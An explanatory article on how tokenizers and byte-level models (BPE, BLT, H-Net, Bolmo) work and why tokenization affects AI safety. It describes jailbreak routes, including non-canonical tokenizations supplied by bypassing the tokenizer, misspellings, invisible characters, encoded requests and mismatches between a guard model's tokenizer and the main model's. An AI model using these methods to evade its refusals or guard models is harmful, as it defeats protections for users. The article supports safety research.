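# Safety problems that come from the tokenizer, and what byte-level language models would change

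## How language models cut up text, and why safety can depend on it

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into chunks, called tokens, before a language model processes it. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and has a number, and the model receives only the numbers. Most large language models work this way, and developers have mostly treated the tokenizer as a routine component. It matters for safety because a model learns to refuse harmful requests from examples that have already gone through the tokenizer. If a request is split into tokens in an unusual way, or spelled in a way that causes an unusual split, the model may answer it even though it refuses the ordinary version. Byte-level language models use the 256 possible bytes as their input and output symbols instead of the fixed vocabulary. Researchers disagree about how many of these failures that change would prevent.

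### Characters and bytes

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives every character its own number, called a code point. The letter h is 104, and Korean syllables, emoji and invisible control characters have code points too. The list keeps growing. Version 18.0, which Unicode (2026) announced in September, added 13,007 characters and brought the total to 172,808.

Using code points directly as a model's input symbols would have two drawbacks, according to the tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025). The vocabulary would be very large, and it would go out of date whenever the standard changed. The usual solution to both problems is UTF-8, the encoding of nearly every web page, which writes each character as one to four bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). Unaccented English letters take one byte each. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*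 (Yergeau, 2003), which defines the encoding, gives examples of longer characters. The Greek capital alpha takes two bytes, the three characters of the Japanese word for "Japanese" take nine in total, and a Chinese character meaning "stump of tree" takes four.

Each character has exactly one valid encoding, so a given string of characters always yields the same bytes. Two strings that look the same can still yield different bytes. The Latin capital A is the single byte 41 in hexadecimal, while the Greek capital alpha, which most fonts draw identically, is the two bytes CE 91.

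A byte-level model needs only 256 symbols to represent all the world's writing, but its sequences are longer. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that tokens in Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, average 4.4 bytes, so the same text is more than four times as long in bytes. A standard model does a full round of computation at every position in the sequence, and it can attend to only a limited number of positions at once. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a limit of 1,024 positions, which in bytes would hold fewer than two hundred words of English.

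### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Tokens are a compromise between bytes and whole words. The usual way to find them is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression technique from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language in order to handle rare words. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could do little with anything outside them.

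BPE starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with a training text of four words, *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, using a dot to mark the end of a word. Their four merges are as follows.

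| Merge | low | lowest | newer | wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| 1: r and · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 2: l and o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 3: lo and w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 4: e and r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

The order of merges is partly arbitrary in such a small sample, because five pairs tie for most frequent at the start, with two occurrences each. The vocabulary now holds the eleven starting symbols (ten letters and the dot) and four merged ones: "r·", "lo", "low" and "er·".

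To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For *lower*, which is not among the four training words, merge 1 joins the r to the dot, merges 2 and 3 build "low", and merge 4 builds "er·". This gives two tokens, [low, er·]. If the last two letters are swapped to make *lowre*, only merges 2 and 3 apply, which leaves four tokens, [low, r, e, ·]. A single typo can thus cause fragmentation, the splitting of a word into more and smaller tokens than usual.

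Real vocabularies work the same way on a larger scale. GPT-2's has 50,257 entries. Karpathy and Turgutlu show that its tokenizer cuts the word "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbers 30,642 and 1,634, and that it keeps 127 whole but splits 677 in two because of the frequencies in the text it learned from. Each token number picks out one row of a table. The row is a list of values adjusted during training, and everything the model computes afterwards starts from those values. The model never receives the letters themselves. It can learn a good deal about how its tokens are spelled, but it must infer this from its training text.

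### One text, many tokenizations

A BPE tokenizer is deterministic, so it always cuts the same text into the same tokens. This sequence is the text's canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually allows other sequences that spell the same text, called non-canonical tokenizations. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of *penguin*, which Llama 3's tokenizer cuts as [p, enguin], although the vocabulary also allows [peng, uin].

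A word of *n* characters can be segmented in up to 2^(*n*−1) ways, because each of the *n* − 1 gaps between characters can be cut or left uncut. For the seven letters of *penguin*, the maximum is 64. A word reaches its maximum only if every possible piece is in the vocabulary. With its dot, *lower* has six symbols and so at most 32 segmentations, but the toy vocabulary above allows only nine (three ways to spell "low" times three ways to spell "er·"), one of which is canonical.

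With a large vocabulary, the number of possible tokenizations comes closer to the maximum. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52 tokenizations of the word *Tokens* under Llama 2's vocabulary. (Six letters would allow only 32, so the count presumably includes the marker that Llama 2 places before a word to stand for a space, which raises the maximum to 64.) The number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the paper's one-paragraph abstract has more than 10^267 tokenizations.

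Language models normally train only on canonical tokenizations, and they usually give the alternatives very little probability. Geh and colleagues found an exception in Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. Its canonical tokenization of *tongueless* has three pieces, one of which spans the boundary between *tongue* and *less*. The model gives this version a probability of 0.474, and [tongue, less] 0.518. They also found that models generate non-canonical sequences on their own, more often as the output gets longer, and mostly in code or in languages other than English.

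Text typed into a chat window always reaches the model in its canonical tokenization, because the tokenizer processes it first. To use a different tokenization, a person has to bypass the tokenizer and give the model token numbers directly. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can do this, but the public interface of a commercial chatbot ordinarily doesn't allow it.

Language models can still understand most of a text when it is cut up in a way unlike anything in their training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models (models with further training to follow instructions) on 20 standard benchmarks, with the text randomly cut into smaller pieces than usual. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. With the text cut into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4%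 and 62.0%. Other tests have had worse results. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, report that non-canonical input reduced the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the loss also varies by language. Because models still understand much of the text, people can use unusual cuts to get harmful answers.

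### Byte-level BPE is not a byte-level model

Byte-level BPE and byte-level language models are different things, despite their similar names. If BPE starts from Unicode characters, its vocabulary needs more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. When Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, typical vocabularies held only 32,000 to 64,000 tokens in total. They therefore started from the 256 bytes and merged upward from there. This method, called byte-level BPE, can represent any text because it can fall back on single bytes.

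Radford and colleagues also had to forbid merges between letters and punctuation, because the procedure otherwise gave "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" separate vocabulary entries.

Byte-level BPE merges bytes into tokens, so the model still receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the earlier discussion of canonical and non-canonical cuts still applies. A byte-level model skips the merging and takes the bytes themselves as input. Because each input symbol represents exactly one byte, every text has only one possible sequence, including the earlier example with 10^267 tokenizations.

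The idea is older than GPT-2. Radford and colleagues tried ordinary byte-level models on their own data and found that they performed worse, and for years the long sequences kept such models small. Some newer designs, such as the Byte Latent Transformer, reduce the computation by grouping bytes into patches, which the model forms as it reads and processes as single units. This whole family of models is commonly called "tokenizer-free", though the label is contested.

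### Where safety measures meet the tokens

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large and largely unfiltered collection, and after this stage it will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Developers then begin safety training by fine-tuning the model on example conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests. Next they train it on preferences, raising the probability of replies that human or automated raters scored higher. In red teaming, testers try to draw out harmful replies so that developers can correct them.

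These examples all pass through the tokenizer. Geh and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Tokenization* that none of the standard techniques accounts for non-canonical tokenizations. They describe safety training as shifting probability from harmful replies to harmless ones, and argue that this shift is centred on the canonical tokenization of each request. For a very different tokenization of the same request, the probabilities may therefore be roughly what they were before safety training. Steger and colleagues relay a related argument that the first stage of training gives a model some tolerance for strange input because it uses a vast body of text full of typing errors and odd formats, whereas fine-tuning datasets are small and clean.

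A guard model is a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. It can run before the main model, after it, or both. Most guard models are themselves language models with their own tokenizers, so the guard and the main model may cut the same sentence differently. If the system turns incoming tokens back into text before passing them to the guard, the guard's tokenizer cuts the text in its own canonical way, and the attacker's choice of cuts is lost. A guard that takes token numbers directly receives the attacker's unusual cuts.

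### The failures in question, and three views of their cause

Five phenomena come up again and again in this literature, and they have less in common than the shared word "tokenization" suggests.

In the purest case, the text of the request stays the same and only its token sequence changes. Altered spelling changes the text itself, through typing errors, inserted spaces or look-alike letters, and the new token sequence is the canonical one for the new text. Adding invisible characters also counts as altered spelling. Unicode now recommends that software display stray variation selectors (characters that normally adjust the look of the preceding character), because researchers have used runs of them to attack AI applications.

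Encoded requests put the whole request into a code or notation, such as a cipher, formal logic or Base64, which rewrites data using 64 ordinary characters. Under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens, are vocabulary entries that appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn proper values for them. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made earlier GPT models go off topic. The last of the five is defences that rely on tokenization. Some filters, for instance, split an incoming prompt into tokens again in the hope of breaking an attack, and these would need replacing if models stopped using tokens.

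One view is that the tokenizer is the weak point because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways, and safety training covers only one of them. On this view, a model that read plain bytes would avoid the problem.

A second view is that the cause lies in the safety training. A model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training never covered, a failure called mismatched generalization. Unusual tokens are one example of such inputs. The two views overlap, since Geh and colleagues, whose attack works entirely through the tokenizer, also ask whether safety should be part of the first stage of training rather than an adjustment at the end.

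The third view is that byte-level models still contain a tokenizer, because some part of the model has to find the units in a stream of bytes. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) write that byte-level approaches "do not eliminate tokenizer design so much as relocate it". They focus on efficiency and linguistic structure, and do not discuss attacks. But if they are right, a weakness now found in the tokenizer could reappear in whichever part of the model takes over its job.

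## How byte-level and patch-based models work

Byte-level designs differ mainly in how they handle the extra computation that their longer sequences require. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, part of this computation is attention, the operation that lets each position use information from earlier ones. But Pagnoni and colleagues point out that in large models most of it happens in the feed-forward layers, which run separately at every position. More efficient attention therefore helps mainly small models, and to make a large byte-level model practical, designers have to run its biggest layers less often than once per byte.

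### Early designs

ByT5, a 2021 model from Google, read text one byte at a time. It handled noisy text better than token-based models and was competitive with them after training on a quarter as much data, but it had to run every byte through the full model.

MegaByte, which Meta introduced in 2023, groups bytes into patches of a fixed size and runs its large transformer once per patch. A small model then turns the output back into bytes. With four-byte patches, the large transformer runs a quarter as often as it would if it processed each byte separately. The weakness is that patch boundaries don't depend on content, so the same word can be split differently. "The tea" becomes "The " and "tea", while "My tea" becomes "My t" and "ea". The model also uses as much computation on four spaces in a computer program as on four characters of a dense formula.

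SpaceByte (2024) starts a new patch after each space or similar character, so the same word always forms the same patch. This method works poorly for some languages and kinds of text, and the developer can't choose the average patch size. In tests by Pagnoni and colleagues, SpaceByte did better than MegaByte, but with equal computation it fell well short of a model using Llama 3's tokenizer.

### How BLT decides where a patch begins

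The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of answering "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of "Mozart" is hard to predict, but the rest are easy once the M is known. A large transformer therefore helps with predicting the M but is mostly unnecessary for the letters after it.

A separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters measures the difficulty. It trains on the same kind of data as BLT itself and considers up to 512 bytes of context. At each position *i* it gives a probability *p*(*v*) to each of the 256 possible values *v* of the next byte. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the small model is:

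*H*(*i*) = − Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over all 256 values. Entropy is zero when the small model is certain of the next byte. When all 256 values are equally likely it reaches its maximum, which is 8 bits if the logarithm has base 2. (The formula in the BLT paper lacks the minus sign, evidently by mistake. *KazByte* (2026), which adapts existing models to Kazakh, prints it correctly.)

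Pagnoni and colleagues tried two rules for using entropy to place patch boundaries. Under the global rule, a patch starts at every byte whose entropy exceeds a threshold, *H*(*i*) > θ. Under the relative rule, a patch starts wherever entropy rises by more than θ′ from one byte to the next, *H*(*i*) − *H*(*i*−1) > θ′. The sentence "We drank tea." shows the difference. The entropies below are invented, and an underscore stands for a space.

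| Byte | W | e | _ | d | r | a | n | k | _ | t | e | a | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Change | | −2.9 | −0.7 | +3.1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +2.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 | +0.9 |

With a global threshold of 2.0, patches start at W, d, r and t, which gives [We_, d, rank_, tea.]. The d stands alone because the letter after it is still hard to predict. With a relative threshold of 1.5, patches start only at the first byte, at d and at t, which gives [We_, drank_, tea.]. One-byte patches also occur in practice. In a sentence that ends with "George R.R. Martin", the real model puts the G in one patch and everything from the e to the end of the name in the next.

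The developer sets the threshold to get a chosen average patch size, and can change it after training. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered it from 0.6 to 0.1 in their finished eight-billion-parameter model, which improved its scores but required more steps. So although a text has only one byte sequence, different thresholds can divide it into different patches. A user who can only enter text can influence the patches through its wording, but can't change the threshold.

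The same word can also be split into different patches, because its entropy depends on the preceding text. In repetitive material such as multiple-choice questions, the small model predicts the repeated parts easily, so the patches grow longer and longer. For their largest training run, Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used the relative rule and cleared the small model's context at every new line.

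### From bytes to patches and back

Each of the 256 possible byte values has an embedding, a list of learned numbers, just as each token does in an ordinary model. A single byte carries little information, so BLT adds embeddings for the sequences of three to eight bytes that end at the same position. For the k in "We drank tea.", these sequences are "ank", "rank", "drank", "_drank", "e_drank" and "We_drank", where "_" stands for a space.

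A table with a row for every possible eight-byte sequence would need about 18 quintillion rows. BLT instead has one table of 500,000 rows for each sequence length. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence into a row number, picks the row, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. The embedding of byte *i* is then

*e*(*i*) = *x*(*i*) + Σ *E*ₙ(hash of the last *n* bytes), for *n* from 3 to 8

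where *x*(*i*) is the byte's own embedding and *E*ₙ is the table for sequences of length *n*. BLT divides the result by seven, the number of terms, to keep its size steady.

Pagnoni and colleagues call these hashed embeddings vital for matching token-based models. The embeddings take up a lot of memory because BLT keeps large fixed tables for short byte sequences, even though it has no fixed vocabulary of patches. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, count 4.53 billion parameters in the BLT model labelled "1B", whose official count leaves out these tables.

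The rest of the model has three parts:

- The local encoder is a small transformer that reads the byte embeddings. Each byte can attend to a limited window of earlier bytes, including bytes in other patches. The encoder then builds one vector for each patch by combining the vectors of the bytes in it.
- The latent transformer is the large part. It processes the patch vectors much as an ordinary language model processes tokens, and it does most of the computation.
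- The local decoder is another small transformer. It uses the output of the latent transformer, together with the preceding bytes, to predict the next byte.

The latent transformer is much larger than the encoder and decoder. In the three-billion-parameter version that Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) built in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, the latent transformer has 2.82 billion parameters, the decoder has 160 million and the encoder has 26 million.

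For the patches [We_, drank_, tea.], the latent transformer runs three times instead of thirteen. The decoder predicts each letter of "drank" from the latent transformer's output for "We_" and the bytes already written. It can't use the output for "drank_" because computing that output requires the letters it is trying to predict. After each new byte, the small entropy model checks whether the next byte should begin a new patch. If so, the encoder and the latent transformer process the patch that has just ended, and the decoder continues from their output.

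### Boundaries that don't depend on later text

This procedure works only if the model can place a boundary without seeing the bytes that follow. Pagnoni and colleagues call the requirement incremental patching. If *f* is the function that marks boundaries, then for any text and any position *i*,

*f*(first *i* bytes) = first *i* marks of *f*(whole text)

Adding text at the end must not change earlier patch boundaries. Entropy patching meets this condition because *H*(*i*) depends only on the bytes before position *i*.

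BPE doesn't meet it. With the small vocabulary from the previous section, the unfinished word *lowe* becomes [low, e]. Adding the r and the end-of-word dot changes the split to [low, er·], which removes the boundary after the e. Minixhofer and colleagues give a similar example in which "Hello Wor!" has a boundary after the r but "Hello World!" doesn't, although the text up to that point is identical.

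An ordinary language model can generate text even though token boundaries depend on later text, because it produces whole tokens and doesn't have to determine where each one ends. But when a prompt stops in the middle of a word or after a space, the tokenizer splits the fragment differently than it would in the finished text, which can make the model's continuation odd.

### How H-Net learns its own boundaries

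BLT's entropy model is separate from the main model, and training the main model doesn't improve it. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, a model that learns where to put boundaries while it learns to predict text. Like BLT, it has a small encoder, a large main network and a small decoder.

H-Net compares neighbouring bytes after the encoder has processed them. The idea is that the encoder's vectors should change direction where one meaningful unit ends and another begins. Two learned transformations turn the vector at position *t* into *q*(*t*) and the vector before it into *k*(*t*−1). The boundary score is

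*p*(*t*) = ½ (1 − cos(*q*(*t*), *k*(*t*−1)))

The score is 0 when the two vectors point the same way (a cosine of 1) and 1 when they point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1). A patch starts wherever the score is at least 0.5, which means the vectors are at least 90 degrees apart.

Such a yes-or-no decision is hard to train. Training adjusts parameters in small steps according to how each step would change the error, and a small change in the score usually leaves the decision as it was. H-Net gets around this by blending each patch's output with the outputs before it:

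blended(*j*) = *P*(*j*) · output(*j*) + (1 − *P*(*j*)) · blended(*j*−1)

Here *P*(*j*) is the boundary score at the start of patch *j*. A score of 1 leaves the patch's output unchanged, and a score of 0.5 mixes it equally with what came before. Training can improve the score because it now affects the prediction gradually. The blending also limits the damage from doubtful boundaries.

The model could still make every byte a patch, which would save no computation, or create so few patches that it lost information. Hwang and colleagues discourage both with an extra term in the training error:

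*L* = *N*/(*N*−1) · [(*N*−1)·*F*·*G* + (1−*F*)(1−*G*)]

*F* is the fraction of bytes that start a patch, *G* is the average boundary score and *N* is the target patch size. With a target of six bytes, the term equals 6 if every byte starts a patch, 1.2 if none does and 1 if exactly one in six does. The term has a small weight, so the model can deviate from the target. At that target, H-Net produced patches of 4.7 to 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 bytes of an average GPT-2 token.

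The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups patches into larger patches. Hwang and colleagues tested models with one and two such stages against a transformer with GPT-2's tokenizer, at up to 1.6 billion parameters and with equal data and computation. The one-stage model matched or outperformed the transformer. The two-stage model overtook the transformer on text prediction after 30 billion bytes of training, and matched a token-based transformer twice its size on benchmarks. They did not compare H-Net with BLT, which they considered too complex to set up as a baseline.

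### Bolmo and its old vocabulary

Bolmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a byte-level model that Minixhofer and colleagues made by converting a token-based one. The seven-billion-parameter version started as Olmo 3. The conversion, called byteification, took less than 1% of a typical training budget. Bolmo keeps Olmo's large transformer as the main network and adds a small encoder and decoder around it.

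It also keeps Olmo's table of token embeddings. For every byte, Bolmo looks up the longest entry in the old vocabulary that ends at that byte, and adds its embedding to the byte's own:

*e*(*i*) = embedding of byte *i* + embedding of the longest old token ending at byte *i*

The small vocabulary from the previous section shows how this works, with the dot again marking the end of a word.

| Text | Longest vocabulary entry ending at each symbol |
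|---|---|
| lower· | l, lo, low, e, r, er· |
| lowre· | l, lo, low, r, e, · |

In the misspelled version, the entry "er·" no longer matches, so the misspelling still changes which token embeddings reach the model, even though the model reads bytes. Every byte also contributes its own embedding, so the spelling information remains available. Minixhofer and colleagues write that they could have dropped the old table and reached the same performance with a larger encoder, but keeping the table made the model faster.

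Bolmo's patches also follow the boundaries of Olmo's tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues trained its boundary predictor to copy them, and it quickly matched them on more than 99% of bytes. The predictor uses the same cosine formula as H-Net, except that it compares the current byte with the next one, which gives it one byte of lookahead when predicting whether a patch ends.

A model that looks ahead when placing patch boundaries can't patch incrementally, but it can place them better. For example, "flowerbed" divides naturally after the r. A predictor without lookahead would have to decide whether to place a boundary there before knowing if the word was "flowerbed" or "flowers".

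When Bolmo writes text, it can't use the predictor because the next byte doesn't exist yet. The decoder instead chooses among 512 symbols, two for each of the 256 possible bytes. One is the ordinary byte, and the other is the same byte but also ends the patch. The input still uses only the 256 ordinary bytes.

### How well the models perform

According to Pagnoni and colleagues, BLT was the first byte-level transformer to match the performance of token-based models as both grew. They trained models of up to eight billion parameters on up to four trillion bytes. The largest averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming, compared with 60.0% for a model that used Llama 3's tokenizer and was trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

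That was a controlled comparison, and the token-based model in it was far from the best available. Minixhofer and colleagues compared finished models instead.

| Average score (%) | Bolmo 7B | BLT 7B | Olmo 3 7B (token-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 40.7 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 15.7 | 55.3 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 65.5 | 49.0 | 66.3 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 75.8 | 56.6 | 77.7 |
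| Written answers to questions | 70.9 | 68.4 | 72.4 |

The models were trained on different data, and probably on very different amounts of it, so BLT's low scores don't show that its architecture is worse. Bolmo shows that a byte-level model can come close to a good token-based model of the same size, but it inherited most of its ability from that model, Olmo 3. Continued training explains much of the remaining gap, since Olmo 3 also scored lower after Minixhofer and colleagues trained it further on Bolmo's data.

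Researchers do not all agree on how long patches should be. Pagnoni and colleagues argued for long ones, because a model that takes fewer steps can be larger and still use the same amount of compute to run. In their test, a 6.6-billion-parameter BLT model with eight-byte patches took as much compute to run as a 3.9-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's tokenizer. The BLT model performed worse at first, but better after about a trillion bytes of training.

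Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained 988 BLT models and found that patches of about four bytes gave the best results for a given amount of training compute. The best size fell from 3.69 bytes to 3.33 as training compute increased twentyfold. In a comparison of two models that needed similar compute to run, one with 3.3 billion parameters and four-byte patches scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, while one with 6.7 billion parameters and eight-byte patches scored 68.6%.

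The two results may be compatible. Going by their compute formula, Limisiewicz and colleagues trained both of their models on roughly 400 billion bytes, less than half of what BLT needed to overtake token-based models in the earlier test. They also left out the hashed embeddings.

The best patch size also depends on the language. It was 3.7 bytes for English, 5.7 for Russian and 8.1 for Hindi, whose script needs several bytes per character. Popular tokenizers, including Llama 3's, cut Hindi into pieces much smaller than 8.1 bytes.

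Two later studies return to plain transformers that process every byte in full. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that these predict text better than token-based transformers with the same number of parameters, but worse than ones trained with the same amount of computation. Running a token-based model's layers four times over removed most of its disadvantage at equal parameter count, so the benefit of bytes in this comparison seems to come largely from the extra computation.

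Wang and colleagues also examined the byte-level model's internals while it copied strings of English words written without spaces. In the middle layers, attention was concentrated at a few positions near the ends of words. They then averaged the vectors within each group of about four bytes and ran 7 of the 28 layers on the averages alone. Performance hardly changed, although the model had not been trained for this. The same intervention badly damaged a token-based model's performance. A byte-level model can evidently form something like patches without being designed to.

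The other study concerns distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher for models of about one billion parameters. The teacher predicts tokens, so they had to convert its probabilities into probabilities for bytes. For example, the probability that the next byte is an "i" is the total probability of all tokens that begin with "i". Some tokens are also the beginning of longer ones, as "is" is of "isk", so they added a symbol to mark the end of a token.

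The byte-level students started out worse than the token-based ones but later overtook them, eventually needing only one-sixth of the training data to match them. Marathe and colleagues extrapolate from fitted curves to predict a final advantage of up to 4%. The byte-level students with the extra symbol needed more than six times as much computation for the same text. A developer with that much computation could train a larger token-based model instead, unless the finished model had to stay small.

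### Why bits-per-byte is not a neutral measure

Many of these comparisons use bits-per-byte, which is the number of bits a model needs to encode a text, divided by the number of bytes in it. A model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits. Researchers commonly treat the measure as independent of the tokenizer, since the number of bytes is the same for every model. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that this is wrong. The measure is a product of two quantities that both depend on the tokenizer:

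bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

Bits per byte is biased toward token-based models, which score better than byte-level models even before training. An untrained byte-level model gives each of 256 bytes the same probability, so it needs 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token, which is only 3.9 bits per byte at 4.4 bytes per token.

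A better bits-per-byte score doesn't reliably mean a more capable model either. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that had the same layers and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Bits-per-byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on each of four benchmarks. One reason is that bits-per-byte counts every bit of a correct answer, including bits that only determine its form, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest.

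Ideally, a measure would give the best score only to the true probabilities, give identical predictions the same score, and give all untrained models the same score. There is a proof that no measure can do all three. Bits-per-byte doesn't give all untrained models the same score.

The problem is most serious in comparisons between byte-level and token-based models, where benchmark scores are better evidence. It matters less for the patch sizes that Limisiewicz and colleagues compared within BLT, because those models all choose among the same 256 bytes and would all start at 8 bits per byte before training.

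### Speed

Patches reduce the amount of calculation, but generation is still slow because BLT writes one byte at a time. Kallini and colleagues explain that the computer has to load the model's parameters from memory at each step, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. A token-based model produces about four bytes per step, while BLT has to run its decoder separately for each byte. Kallini and colleagues propose three remedies and estimate how much less data each would load from memory than ordinary BLT.

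| Method | How it works | Estimated saving | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-speculation | The decoder drafts bytes beyond the end of the patch, and the full model checks them | Up to 77% | None |
| Diffusion | The decoder fills in a block of 4, 8 or 16 blank bytes, several at a time | Over 50%, and up to 92% with blocks of 16 | Lower scores, especially on programming with large blocks |
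| Diffusion with verification | The decoder fills in a block, and the full model checks it | Up to 81% | Smaller loss than with diffusion alone |

In self-speculation, the model keeps the drafted bytes up to the first one that differs from its own prediction. If it always picks the most probable byte, the output is identical to that of ordinary BLT. Kallini and colleagues calculated the savings rather than timing the models, and they assumed that the computer handles few requests at once.

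*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) measured the running time of a model that predicts several bytes of a patch at once and keeps those predicted with high confidence. The model had one of the best combinations of speed and quality on three of four tasks, but it had only 373 million parameters.

Bolmo is closer to practical use. Its speed depends on patch length, and it becomes faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch. Patches that long require further training and reduce accuracy somewhat.

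### Adoption

In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens. In January 2026, Alqahtani and colleagues wrote that tokenization "underlies every large language model", and in May, Kallini and colleagues noted the "limited adoption" of byte-level models. Schaeffer and Koyejo, also in 2026, called tokenization a fundamental component of modern language models. These are general statements, and none of them rests on a check of each new commercial model.

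Kallini and colleagues blame the slow adoption of byte-level models mainly on the amount of computation they need. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that the way researchers test these models is also responsible. In most studies, researchers train a byte-level model and a token-based model from scratch and compare the two. But the developers of leading models keep improving their data and training methods, and a byte-level project would need a very large investment to keep up. Byteification is meant to avoid that expense by starting from a model that already has those improvements.

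## The case that the tokenizer is the weak point

On the view that the tokenizer is to blame, safety training teaches a model to refuse when certain tokens appear, while pretraining, which is far larger, teaches it to understand the same request in many other tokens. The model would then understand a harmful request that is split in an unfamiliar way but fail to refuse it. This account requires that refusals depend on particular words, and that the model still understands those words when they are split into tokens that don't trigger a refusal.

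### Refusals depend on individual words

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmful prompts that all eight had answered and added one unrelated word with a harmful meaning to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one word with a more innocent synonym. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

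Different harmful words, though, shift a model's internal values in much the same direction just before it begins its answer, so the models don't seem to work from a list of forbidden words. Refusals rose when Zhang and colleagues added this shift artificially and fell when they subtracted it. In one model, they could predict the size of a word's shift fairly well from its input embedding alone, with a correlation of 0.78. That fits the tokenizer account, because a word that is cut differently starts from different embeddings. But these experiments used normally spelled words in their normal tokens, so they support the idea of a trigger but don't show that unusual cuts disable it.

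### The same text in different tokens

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues tested the cuts themselves by leaving every letter of a request unchanged. They needed a way to say how far a tokenization is from the canonical one, and adapted edit distance, which counts the changes that turn one sequence into another. Inserting a token costs one and deleting a token costs nothing, so

*d*(canonical, new) = number of tokens in the new sequence that the canonical one doesn't have in the same place

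Llama 3 normally splits *penguin* into [p, enguin]. The alternative [peng, uin] has a distance of 2, because neither of its tokens appears in the normal split. Splitting the word into seven single letters gives a distance of 6, because p was already a token. The paper's appendix gives a shortcut that counts the boundaries between tokens, but it yields 1 for [peng, uin], which doesn't match the main definition. The distance never exceeds the number of characters, and most tokenizations of a text have a distance of about half that number.

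To test how much meaning survives a non-canonical tokenization, Geh and colleagues wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, with four answers each. They sampled 128 tokenizations of the questions at each distance from the canonical one and left the answers in canonical form. They took the answer a model gave the highest probability as its choice. They tested Llama 3 (one billion parameters), Gemma 2 (two billion) and OLMo 2 (seven billion). Accuracy fell smoothly as distance grew, with no sudden drop near the canonical tokenization. Fifteen questions are very few, but Zheng and colleagues' results on 20 benchmarks support the same conclusion.

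#### Scoring the answers

Testing whether refusals survive is harder, because a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful. Geh and colleagues used a scoring method that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, developed for this problem. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse. A second language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

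score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

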